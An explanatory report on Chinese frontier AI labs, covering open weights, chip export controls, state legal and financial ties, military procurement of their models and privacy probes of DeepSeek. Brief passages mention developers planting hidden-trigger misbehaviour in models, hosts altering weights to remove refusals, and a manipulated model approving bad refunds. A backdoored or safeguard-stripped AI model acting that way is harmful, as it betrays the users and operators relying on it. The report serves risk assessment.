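# Chinese frontier AI labs: state ties, trust in their open models, and American controls on AI chips

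## The labs, open weights and computing power

Chinese frontier AI labs are companies in China that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available. The best known abroad are DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM). Many of their models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the weights (the billions or trillions of numbers, set during training, that turn an input into an output) and run the model on their own machines. OpenAI and Anthropic, the leading American developers, keep the weights of their best models private and sell access instead.

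Chinese law can oblige companies to cooperate with the state, and foreign users and governments disagree about how much this affects whether they can trust a model they can download or an app that runs on servers in China. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the advanced chips that labs use to train and run their models, and analysts disagree about how far this has slowed Chinese labs.

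### The main developers

Of the eight developers that matter most here, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are large internet companies with their own AI labs, and the other five began as AI start-ups.

| Developer (models) | Founding | Owner or listing | Main model, early December 2026 | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | 2023, Hangzhou | Grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer; plans a listing | V4-Pro (August); V4.1-Flash (September) | Open |
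| Alibaba (Qwen) | 1999, Hangzhou | New York and Hong Kong listings | Qwen4-Max (November) | Closed; a smaller Qwen4 model is open |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | 2023, Beijing | Venture-backed start-up | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October) | Open |
| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu (GLM) | 2019, Beijing | Hong Kong listing, January 2026 | GLM-5.4 (November) | Promised, no date |
| MiniMax | 2021, Shanghai | Hong Kong listing, early 2026 | M4 (December) | Promised within weeks |
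| StepFun (Step) | 2023, Shanghai | Start-up | Step series | Open for some, such as Step-3 (2025) |
| Tencent (Hunyuan, Hy) | 1998, Shenzhen | Hong Kong listing | Hy4 (November) | Open |
| ByteDance (Doubao, Seed) | 2012, Beijing | Private; also the founder of TikTok | Seed series, behind the Doubao app | Flagship closed |

Some of the start-ups have grown very quickly. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai. Its market value rose from $7 billion at its listing to about $65 billion in mid-July 2026, on 2025 revenue of $105 million, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. Z.ai grew this much while on the US Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which nobody may send controlled American goods without a licence. DeepSeek has raised about 100 billion yuan (roughly $15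 billion) ahead of its planned listing, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek drops enhanced coding agent with aim to rival Anthropic* (2026).

The last column of the table changes from launch to launch. Moonshot put K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Tencent (2026) announced Hy4 on 4 November and promised weights "in the coming days". They appeared on 20 November, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). Alibaba kept its new flagship closed that month, according to Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026). Its August predecessor, Qwen3.8-Max, had been the first of the Max line with downloadable weights, according to a post on the Korean PyTorch forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과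 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). Alibaba then released the weights of a much smaller sibling, Qwen4-35B-A3B, on 4 December, according to *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips* in the Chinese state-run Global Times.

Z.ai and MiniMax fall in between. Z.ai first offered GLM-5.4 to customers through its paid coding subscription, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). Z.ai says it will publish the weights once it has finished safety work on them but has set no date, according to Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*; it released the weights of the previous version, GLM-5.3, two weeks after launch, as promised. MiniMax hopes to release M4's weights within a few weeks of the model's 3 December launch, after internal and outside safety reviews, according to Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for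 Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026). "Chinese models are open" was therefore a fair summary for much of 2025 and 2026, but by December 2026 it was true of only some models.

### Downloading a model and using a service

The DeepSeek app is a hosted service. It sends the user's question to the company's computers, which run the model and return the answer. An API, the interface through which other programs send requests, works the same way. The provider can log the exchange, filter inputs and outputs, add instructions that the user never sees, and switch to a new version overnight.

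Someone who downloads a model's weights gets a fixed set of files to run on their own hardware, with whatever filters they choose to add. The developer cannot read their questions or change or withdraw their copy. A third company can also download the weights and sell access to the model from its own servers. Users' questions then go to that company, even though the model comes from China.

To assess Z.ai's GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, with Nvidia chips. It did not test Z.ai's API, and it warned that the API might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. It also pointed out that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can get around its safeguards, for example by altering the weights so that the model no longer refuses requests.

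Under a policy of 3 December 2026, DeepSeek approves the publication of a model's files separately from its release through the website or API, as Exame explained in *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). DeepSeek plans to test models it is considering for download with the service's protective filters switched off, since those filters are not included in the files.

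Labs that release open weights usually keep the training data and code private, and their licences can carry conditions. Under Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a company that sells the model to others as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must show the Kimi name.

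K3.1 Pro has about 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, or 1.4 terabytes compressed to half a byte per parameter, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Nvidia's B300, one of the largest AI chips on sale, has 288 gigabytes of fast memory. The full files would fill about twenty B300s and the compressed files about five, and running the model would take additional memory. Anyone may download such a model, but in practice only companies, universities and governments run it; everyone else rents access from a host or uses a smaller model.

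### What training and running a model demand

AI models use computing power, or compute, in three main stages that place different demands on hardware. Compute is usually measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point.

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest. The model reads trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words), predicts each next one, and adjusts its parameters after every error. A common rule of thumb for the total is

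compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters active for each token and D the number of tokens in the training data. Predicting a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to correct each parameter takes about four more. Suppose a model activates 66 billion parameters per token, as MiniMax's M4 does, and trains on 30 trillion tokens, a round number chosen for illustration. That comes to about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nvidia's H100 chip, at 40% of its peak speed, manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so 10,000 of them would need about five weeks. They would also have to exchange results constantly, which is why the speed of the links between chips matters nearly as much as the chips themselves.

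Post-training then turns the raw predictor into a useful model. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task such as fixing a bug, a checker scores the attempt, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Reinforcement learning used to add little to the total compute. For M4, MiniMax used 20% as much compute on it as on pretraining, the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻 reported in *股价大涨超40%！MiniMax，重磅发布* (2026). Post-training also lets a lab improve a model without repeating pretraining. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro from the K3 base with a large round of reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields, according to IT之家.

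Inference is running the finished model to answer users. One token takes little computation, about 130 billion operations for a model like M4, but the total grows with every user and every page of text. When Moonshot launched K3 on 17 July 2026, demand exceeded its computing capacity, and it had to stop taking new subscriptions within three days (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*).

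Memory is often the tighter limit at this stage. M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters but uses only a small share of them for each token, a design known as a mixture of experts. This reduces the arithmetic, but the system must still store all the parameters and move the ones it needs to the processor at every step. It also keeps a cache of intermediate results for the conversation so far, which can run to a million tokens. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor, is designed to deliver this data fast enough.

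MiniMax named HBM as its biggest constraint in developing M4, according to Mediasat, and its engineers cut the cache to a quarter of its earlier size and moved most of it to ordinary solid-state drives. The company claims that, with these changes, M4 on Huawei's Ascend 950DT chip delivers three times the throughput of Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300, although the Huawei chip has half the memory and 13% of the computing speed. Part of that gain comes from M4 being a lighter model, since it activates 66 billion parameters per token and Kimi K3.1 Pro activates about 104 billion.

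Weaker chips can serve users, but they bring in less revenue per chip. DeepSeek said on 1 December that it was running V4.1-Flash for large numbers of customers on Huawei's Ascend 950DT. The Singapore newspaper 联合早报 reported in *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* that, at equal prices to customers, each Huawei chip earned about 37% as much per hour as an unnamed competitor's chip. DeepSeek did not disclose chip or electricity costs, so the figure does not show which chip is cheaper to run.

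Training has been harder to move to Chinese chips. Until recently, Chinese firms largely preferred Nvidia's more powerful chips for it, according to *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. DeepSeek is now reportedly training its next flagship models on Huawei chips, and Alibaba's chief executive has said that the next Qwen models are training on the company's own chips. A model that runs on Chinese chips was not necessarily trained on them. For example, MiniMax adapted M4 to run on Huawei's and Alibaba's chips but did not train it on Chinese chips, according to 每日经济新闻.

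### Why chips are a point of control

Advanced chips are the easiest thing a lab needs for a government to restrict, because they are physical objects that only a handful of companies make. Research ideas spread through papers, engineers change employers, and people in other countries can download published weights within hours.

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips. AMD is its main rival in selling them, while Google and Amazon design their own. Nvidia also benefits from its CUDA software, because developers have written much of their code in it and would have to rewrite and retune that code to switch suppliers. Very few chip designers own a factory that can make AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them. For the finest patterns, TSMC depends on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea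 and Micron in the United States produce nearly all the high-bandwidth memory these chips use.

Most of these firms are American, and the rest use American technology or are in countries with close ties to Washington. This lets the United States write rules for the whole chain. It does so partly by grading chips on total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. China has its own chip designers, led by Huawei, and its own chip factories, but those factories lack ASML's most advanced machines, and HBM is relatively scarce in China.

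The chip controls leave significant gaps because a lab can use a chip without owning it. Many Chinese companies rented computing power from data centres in South-East Asia after Washington tightened its rules in 2023. Publishing weights also eases the shortage, because other companies then supply the chips for inference. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, gave this as one reason Chinese start-ups release their models, since limited access to semiconductors makes it hard to serve users and train the next model at the same time. By that account, the chip controls help make Chinese labs more open. He also listed attention from investors and recruits, and the possibility that foreign developers may later buy Chinese cloud services.

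### DeepSeek-R1, January 2025

DeepSeek's release of R1 joined the questions about trust and chips in one public argument. The company launched R1 on 20 January 2025, according to its developer documentation. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek built it by post-training V3, a general model from the previous month, and in the company's own tests it performed close to OpenAI's o1, then the best-known reasoning model. Anyone could download the weights under a permissive licence or use R1 free in DeepSeek's app, which soon topped Apple's American download chart. DeepSeek had trained on H800s, chips that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the American rules of 2022. It estimated the cost of V3's final training run at under $6 million, which many readers mistook for the cost of the whole project. On 27 January Nvidia lost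 nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. As Webster put it, DeepSeek had shown that China was less far behind than the world, and probably many Chinese officials, had thought. Officials in several countries asked whether their citizens should be sending questions to servers in China, and whether a Chinese company's model could be safe even on a domestic server. In Washington, some saw R1 as proof that the chip controls had failed, while others replied that DeepSeek had trained on hardware it bought before the rules tightened and that the controls' main effects were still to come.

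## How Chinese AI labs are tied to the state

In early 2025, officials in other countries asked whether their citizens should send questions to DeepSeek's servers. Their main concern was what the Chinese state could make the company do. Law, money, the Communist Party and the armed forces all connect the state to the labs, but these connections can involve control, influence or simply use of a lab's products. The state controls a lab if it can decide what the lab does, for instance by ordering it to hand over user records. It influences a lab if the lab adjusts its plans to please officials who give out money, permits and contracts. Sometimes a state body merely uses the product. An army, for example, can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's help or knowledge.

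### Duties under Chinese law

Foreign critics most often cite the National Intelligence Law, which China's legislature passed in June 2017 and amended in April 2018. Under Article 7, organisations and citizens must "support, cooperate with, and collaborate in national intelligence work", in accordance with the law, and must keep secret whatever they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask them for "necessary support, assistance and cooperation". Anyone who obstructs the agencies risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the act amounts to a crime. The law also requires the agencies to respect human rights and the lawful interests of individuals and organisations.

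Several other laws impose similar duties. The National Security Law of 2015 requires citizens and organisations to give "necessary support and assistance" to state security, the police and the relevant military bodies, according to the legal reference site China Justice Observer. Under the counter-espionage law of 2014, revised in 2023, organisations "may not refuse" to provide information during an investigation, according to China Justice Observer (2020). Under the Cybersecurity Law of 2017, companies that run networks must give technical help to the police and state security. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, they must cooperate when those bodies need data for national security or a criminal case, and they need official permission before giving data stored in China to a foreign court or police force.

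The extent of these duties has been disputed since Western governments began to exclude Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, from their networks. The disagreement is over whether the words "in accordance with the law" limit what an agency can ask, and whether the duty still applies when a Chinese company operates abroad.

Those who read the law broadly see no real limit on either point. *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece in the American national security publication The Cipher Brief, describes cooperation as a requirement for "all Chinese everywhere". John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, applied the same reading to AI when he opened an inquiry into American companies that use Chinese models. According to Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*, he said Chinese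 AI firms are "beholden to Chinese law" and could pass on data they collect from those companies if Beijing asked. Airbnb, one of the companies he named, later told investigators that it ran its customised Qwen models on machines in the United States, so Alibaba would not receive the data.

Beijing rejects the broad reading. According to the Financial Times, Zhang Yesui, then a vice-minister of foreign affairs, accepted in 2019 that organisations must assist intelligence work but said that China "asks companies to strictly abide by local laws" when they operate abroad. In *U.S. shall stop accusing China's National Intelligence Law*, the lawyer Edward Lehman told CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster, that Mike Pence, then the American vice-president, had "completely misread" Article 7 and that the United States has equivalent rules.

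Huawei also commissioned a legal opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun and sent it to the American telecoms regulator. Zhong Lun concluded that Chinese law protects Huawei from being used for state hacking, and the London firm Clifford Chance broadly agreed after a review, according to Wccftech's *US Legal Expert*. But Donald Clarke, a law professor at George Washington University who examined both documents, concluded that the government could still force Huawei to build a backdoor (a hidden way into its equipment). In his view, statutory limits do little to restrain the security services when no independent court will enforce them.

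Clarke's objection is hard to answer because the narrow reading depends on a company being able to successfully refuse an unlawful request. Anyone who receives a request under Article 7 must keep it secret, so the lack of known cases involving AI labs is weak evidence for both sides.

Whether the law applies abroad also matters less for most AI labs than it did for Huawei, whose equipment sat in other countries' networks. DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou and states in its privacy policy that it stores users' data in China, where nobody disputes that the law applies. The question is more open for a company such as Alibaba, which also rents out computing from data centres abroad. China Kennisnetwerk (2026), a Dutch research network, describes a long-term Chinese strategy to build a legal framework that extends beyond the country's borders and covers sanctions and trade disputes as well as security.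 That makes it harder to assume that Beijing has no power over a foreign data centre.

In one recent case, information moved from a lab to the state. On 14 August 2026 Z.ai published a ledger of security flaws it had found in other companies' software. The consulting firm Garnaut Global, run by former Australian and American security officials, counted 2,436 flaws in products from Microsoft, Intel, Google and other Western companies, and found that Z.ai had told the affected companies about only 5% of them. Ten days later Z.ai replaced the ledger with a notice that the Chinese government would manage such flaws through several databases, one of which the Ministry of State Security runs. This is Garnaut's account, which Bloomberg reported in *Z.ai founders worked on research funded by China institute* (The Straits Times). Bloomberg did not report whether an agency ordered the change or Z.ai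 offered it.

### Filing and content rules

The state controls the labs most clearly through rules on what their services may tell people in China. In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, joined six other agencies in issuing the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect that August. Under Article 4, providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the country's image or promotes separatism. The article also bans content that many countries prohibit, such as child pornography and incitement to ethnic hatred.

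A provider whose service could shape public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator before launch. Under the February 2024 technical standard for this assessment, the provider tests its model on a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. In a random sample, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a list of questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a list it should answer, so a provider cannot pass by blocking everything political. After launch, the provider must stop any illegal output it finds, correct the model and report the matter. It must also explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors on request.

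The measures cover services offered to the public inside China, but not research, internal company use or copies of a model run abroad. Recorded Future, an American threat intelligence company, judged in 2025 that the rules probably slow Chinese developers of public products but are unlikely to hold back work at the frontier. But a lab usually trains one model for both the Chinese and foreign markets, so foreign users may encounter some of the behaviour that the rules require. The House Select Committee on the CCP claimed in its 2025 report on DeepSeek that the model "covertly censors and manipulates information pursuant to Chinese law".

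### State money and state shareholders

On 20 November 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee published a joint report on Chinese AI models. In the foreword, the committees' Republican chairmen argue, without giving amounts, that leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power. Company filings confirm that the funds and shareholders exist and show the size of their holdings. *Built and Owned* (2026), by WireScreen, a vendor of Chinese corporate data, traces each shareholder of five start-ups to its ultimate owners as of 6 August 2026.

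| Company | Who controls it | Government holding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, founder, with 81.6% | 0.28%, through a national AI fund |
| Moonshot AI | Yang Zhilin, founder, with 51.8% | 18.1%, spread over 18 government bodies |
| Z.ai | Eight shareholders acting together, with 30.2% | 4.9%, and a further 3.5% held by Tsinghua University |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie, founder, with 72.1% of votes at listing | No figure given |
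| StepFun | Founder-led; share register being rebuilt | Shanghai state funds joined in January 2026; size unknown |

Except for MiniMax, the percentages are for the operating company in China, not any parent company abroad. The Z.ai figures come from its listing prospectus, and WireScreen calculated the DeepSeek and Moonshot figures from filings.

Eighteen government bodies hold stakes in Moonshot, but none appears among its 13 direct shareholders because they all invest through funds and partnerships. The national social security fund has the largest stake, at 7.4%, followed by Shenzhen's finance bureau, at 2.7%. Some of this is ordinary pension investment. Other state investors bought in more deliberately. The Beijing AI Industry Fund and the state-owned phone company China Mobile joined Moonshot's $2 billion funding round in May 2026, Yicai Global (2026) reported. Cheng (2026), writing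 in the state-run China Daily, called this one of the clearest signs that a "national team" of investors was gathering behind a chosen group of AI companies.

Local governments have been just as active, and they compete with one another. Within a few weeks in early 2025, Zhipu (now Z.ai) took 300 million yuan from a fund backed by Chengdu's government and 500 million from a company owned by the city of Zhuhai, and a Hangzhou city fund joined a separate round of 1 billion yuan, according to Reuters. Shanghai state funds added $140 million that summer, according to Caixin Global's *China's Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds* (2025). The venture arm of Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, also backed Zhipu in a $400 million deal, according to *How Innovative Is China in AI?* (2024) by ITIF, an American technology policy think tank.

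None of these holdings is close to a majority, and none of the five companies began as a state-owned firm. Liang funded DeepSeek from his own hedge fund. Private technology companies are also major backers. Tencent has invested in all five start-ups and Alibaba in three, although both sell competing models. According to *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026), DeepSeek was raising new money with Tencent's backing in October 2026, so its August percentages may be out of date.

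A small stake can still give the state influence if it comes with special rights. A state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary in 2021 and received one of its three board seats. At DeepSeek, the commercial investors in the June 2026 round reportedly accepted non-voting shares and agreed not to sell for five years. The national AI fund, which holds 0.28%, was the only outside investor to get a vote. The fund cannot outvote Liang, but its vote gives the state a formal say that Tencent lacks.

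Subsidised computing is harder to measure. Several Chinese cities issue vouchers that pay part of a company's bill at a local data centre, but labs rarely disclose how much they receive. *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a report by the German think tank MERICS, found that models and applications benefit from a favourable environment but get less direct state support than other parts of the industry. For the AI sector as a whole, Recorded Future concluded in 2025 that Chinese government funding probably exceeded that of American federal and state governments, but that private investment in American AI companies was far larger.

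The evidence therefore points to state influence over the labs more than state control. A founder who wants cheap data centre space, a stock market listing and government customers has good reason to keep officials content, however much of the company the state owns. The published figures do not settle whether the labs would fail without state money.

### The Party inside companies

China's Company Law provides for Communist Party organisations inside companies, including private ones, and requires firms to give them the conditions they need to operate. Under the Party's constitution, any workplace with three or more full members should form one. In a state-owned enterprise, the Party committee helps to decide major questions. In a private company, it has the narrower formal role of promoting Party policy, encouraging the firm to obey the law and organising Party members on the staff. Alibaba,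 Tencent and ByteDance all have Party committees, but there is little public evidence on whether these committees affect decisions about AI models.

Of 52 leading figures in Chinese AI whom the news site The Wire China profiled in February 2025, seven were Party members, according to WireScreen. Most of the seven were officials or directors of state laboratories, and only one was a chief executive. The leadership also deals with founders directly. Liang attended a meeting between Xi Jinping and private entrepreneurs in February 2025, less than a month after DeepSeek released R1.

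Reports of travel limits suggest firmer pressure, although they rest on unnamed sources. The Wall Street Journal reported that same month that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, fearing they might reveal secrets or be detained. Weeks later The Information, an American technology news site, reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. If the reports are accurate, the state was restricting where a private lab's staff could travel, probably to protect Chinese technology, but this falls well short of telling researchers what to build.

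### Military and intelligence work

Z.ai faces the most detailed allegations. The Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in January 2025 and accused it of helping to modernise China's military through AI research. Officials can list a firm if specific facts give them reasonable cause to believe that it acts against American security or foreign policy interests, but they do not have to publish those facts. The company said the decision "lacked factual basis" and would not substantially affect its business.

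According to the Bloomberg report that described the software ledger, four of Zhipu's founders worked on a research project that ran from January 2018 to December 2021, overlapping with the company's founding in 2019. The National Natural Science Foundation of China and the China General Technology Research Institute (CGTRI) jointly funded its budget of 2.94 million yuan (about $400,000). The researchers built tools to analyse social media posts, detect events and map people's connections, and one goal was a knowledge base of "China-related key persons". Li Juanzi, a Tsinghua professor and Zhipu co-founder, led the project with a CGTRI engineer and a professor from another university.

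On 30 September 2026 Britain's domestic security service, MI5, issued an alert accusing CGTRI of existing mainly to fund research that improves the Ministry of State Security's ability to spy. The Chinese embassy in London called this "baseless". MI5 did not mention Z.ai, and Bloomberg found no evidence of what the founders knew about the institute. The records document shared research with CGTRI before Britain publicly linked it to Chinese intelligence, but they do not show that Z.ai works for the ministry now.

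The House committees went further in an annex to their joint report. They found that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). The committees understand the bureau's work to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They inferred from the visits, with "moderate confidence", that the bureau had a line of contact with Zhipu, but they did not say what anyone had discussed. The visits could have been for a sales pitch, a security inspection or joint work on hacking tools. The report also has a classified annex, so the committees may know more than they published.

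Claims about DeepSeek are more general. In June 2025 a senior American State Department official told the press anonymously that DeepSeek had willingly supported Chinese military and intelligence operations and had provided technology services to PLA research institutions. The official added that DeepSeek's name appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and its suppliers, but did not release the evidence. Earlier that year the Select Committee had found that DeepSeek sent American users' data through infrastructure connected to a company that Washington designates as a Chinese military company, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. The company was China Mobile, China's largest phone operator and now an investor in Moonshot. Because China Mobile is so large, the connection is weak evidence that DeepSeek itself serves the army.

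Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law requires the Pentagon to list Chinese military companies that operate in the United States. Congress defined the term to include firms that contribute to "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of sharing technology between civilian and defence industries, so a listed company does not necessarily make weapons. One way to qualify is to receive certain kinds of state research support. The Pentagon added Tencent in January 2025, and added Alibaba and Baidu in June 2026, according to WireScreen. Tencent and Alibaba deny being military companies.

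### Armies that use open models

Procurement records give firmer evidence of military interest in the models, but they mostly document use. The House committees cited, among others, these notices, which IANS described:

- In October 2024, three months before Zhipu joined the Entity List, a notice called for its GLM models on a military office network, where staff could adapt them.
- In January 2026 the military sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" that could support work with both Qwen and DeepSeek.
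- In May 2026 a military project named DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models for writing software and building AI agents (systems that carry out tasks), all on an internal network with no internet access.
- On 10 July 2026 a notice specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a training ground for computer attack and defence, with support for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

In another notice that July, the military sought DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records and make clinical decisions. The notices describe what the military wanted to buy, but the committees did not identify a live operation in which it had used DeepSeek.

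A contractor can install downloaded weights on a closed network, so none of these notices implies contact with a lab. Chinese military researchers have also reportedly used models from OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which sells to China, to train AI systems for defence (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*). Nobody infers from this that those companies work for the PLA.

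A procurement notice would be stronger evidence if it named the lab as the supplier or required the lab's engineers to tune the model for an attack. The State Department official's claim that DeepSeek provided services to PLA institutes concerns this kind of direct involvement, so it is more serious than a count of mentions in tenders, but it is also much harder to check.

### What American labs owe their own government

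American law also gives the state considerable power over companies. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, intelligence agencies can require communications companies to hand over messages. The FBI can demand certain customer records by letter, often with an order not to disclose the request. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a company served with a valid order must produce data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. American labs also sell to the military, and Bloomberg noted that In-Q-Tel, an investment firm the CIA set up in 1999, has invested in AI start-ups. Lehman's claim that the two countries' rules are alike therefore has some merit.

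American companies, however, sometimes fight the state in public. Yahoo challenged a surveillance order in a secret court in 2008, lost, and later won permission to publish the documents. In 2016 Apple refused to help the FBI unlock a phone. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Chinese labs have no comparable record of taking the security services to court.

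The difference is smaller for someone who lives in neither country. The American surveillance court approves the rules for monitoring foreigners abroad but does not have to approve each foreign target, so a user in Jakarta has little individual protection under either system. They would depend on the company to resist government demands, and on courts that could rule in its favour.

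## What a developer's state ties could change in a model or a service

A government can press a company only over things the company still controls, and a lab controls much less once somebody has downloaded its model. State ties could harm a user in five ways. The user's data could reach servers in China, where the authorities can demand it. Chinese content rules could shape the model's answers. The developer could train the model to misbehave when it meets a hidden trigger. It could put harmful code in the files that come with the weights. It could later raise prices, tighten the licence or stop supplying foreigners. A user's exposure to each risk depends on who runs the model.

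| Possible harm | Developer's own app or API | Weights hosted by a Western cloud | Weights on the user's own machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data reaches China | Yes, if the provider stores data there, as DeepSeek does | No, the cloud company receives it | No, unless other software sends it out |
| Content rules shape answers | Yes, through training and live filters | Only through training | Only through training, and the user can retrain the model |
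| Planted behaviour | Possible, and the developer can add or remove it at any time, even for one customer | Possible, but fixed on the day of publication | Possible, but fixed on the day of publication |
| Harmful code in the files | Only in the phone app; API customers install no model files | The cloud company has to check | The user has to check |
| Change of licence, price or availability | At any time | The host may drop the model or face new licence terms | The existing copy keeps working, but newer versions may not come |

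### One firm, three ways of using a model

Suppose a European travel insurer wants a Chinese model to read claims, draft replies, look up policies and approve refunds below €100. Each claim contains a name, a passport number and often a medical note.

If the insurer uses DeepSeek's API, every claim goes to computers in China, where the company must cooperate with the police and intelligence agencies. The insurer would have to justify that transfer under European privacy law. DeepSeek could also change the model or its filters at any time, and the insurer might notice only when the replies changed. The insurer could keep the claims out of China by using one of the other Chinese companies that run data centres abroad, but it is disputed how far Chinese law reaches there.

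If a cloud company in Frankfurt runs the same weights, DeepSeek receives none of the insurer's claims. The House committees that investigated American users of Chinese models acknowledged that hosting a model on American servers makes it much less likely that user data will go straight to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The insurer has to trust the cloud company instead, and if that company is American, the CLOUD Act applies to it. Changing the host also doesn't remove anything DeepSeek trained into the model.

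When the insurer runs the model on its own machines, no outside company sees the claims. The model only produces text and cannot transmit anything by itself. The insurer's software turns some of that text into an email, a database query or a refund. In InformationWeek's *China’s DeepSeek Suspects Cyberattack as Chatbot Prompts Security Concerns*, Mike Lieberman, the technology chief of the software security firm Kusari, said the main worry for someone who runs a model in isolation is bias, or manipulation that makes it answer wrongly or maliciously. A manipulated model could still approve bad refunds on a computer with no internet connection, so the insurer has to limit what the software lets it do.

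### What regulators and researchers found about data

South Korea was the first country to publish the results of an investigation into DeepSeek. The app launched there on 15 January 2025, and DeepSeek suspended new downloads a month later, after admitting it had given too little thought to Korean privacy law. On 24 April the Personal Information Protection Commission announced that DeepSeek had sent users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without telling users or asking for their consent, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025).

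One of the Chinese companies, ByteDance's cloud affiliate Volcano Engine, also received the text that users typed. DeepSeek said it used the company's services to fix security weaknesses and improve the app. The commission replied that this work did not require users' full prompts, and DeepSeek stopped sending them on 10 April.

The commission estimated that the transfers may have affected about 1.5 million users. That equals the app's roughly 50,000 daily users multiplied by 30 days, so the estimate may count returning users more than once.

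Investigators also found that DeepSeek trained its models on users' prompts and gave them no way to refuse until it added an opt-out on 17 March, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). Its privacy policy had also claimed the right to record users' typing rhythm. DeepSeek said it had never collected this data and had written the clause while still designing the service. Nam Seok, who led the investigation, said that ChatGPT and other services also send data abroad, and that DeepSeek's fault was failing to inform users or get their permission.

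The commission reported no transfer to the Chinese government, and China's foreign ministry said Beijing does not direct companies to collect or store data illegally, according to The Express Tribune's *South Korea accuses China's DeepSeek of transferring data without consent*. The case is evidence of poor privacy practice, not spying, but it shows that users could not tell which companies in China held their prompts. All of those companies have the same legal duty to help the security services.

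The commission's recommendations were not binding. DeepSeek accepted some of them, published a Korean privacy policy and reopened downloads on 28 April, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

On 27 June 2025 the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content because it unlawfully sent users' personal data to China. The two companies had to decide whether to block it. EU law lets a company transfer personal data outside the EU only if the data keeps a comparable level of protection, which depends partly on what the foreign state can demand. Chinese intelligence and data laws therefore count against DeepSeek even if no official ever asks for user data. Several governments had already restricted the app before the Berlin report.

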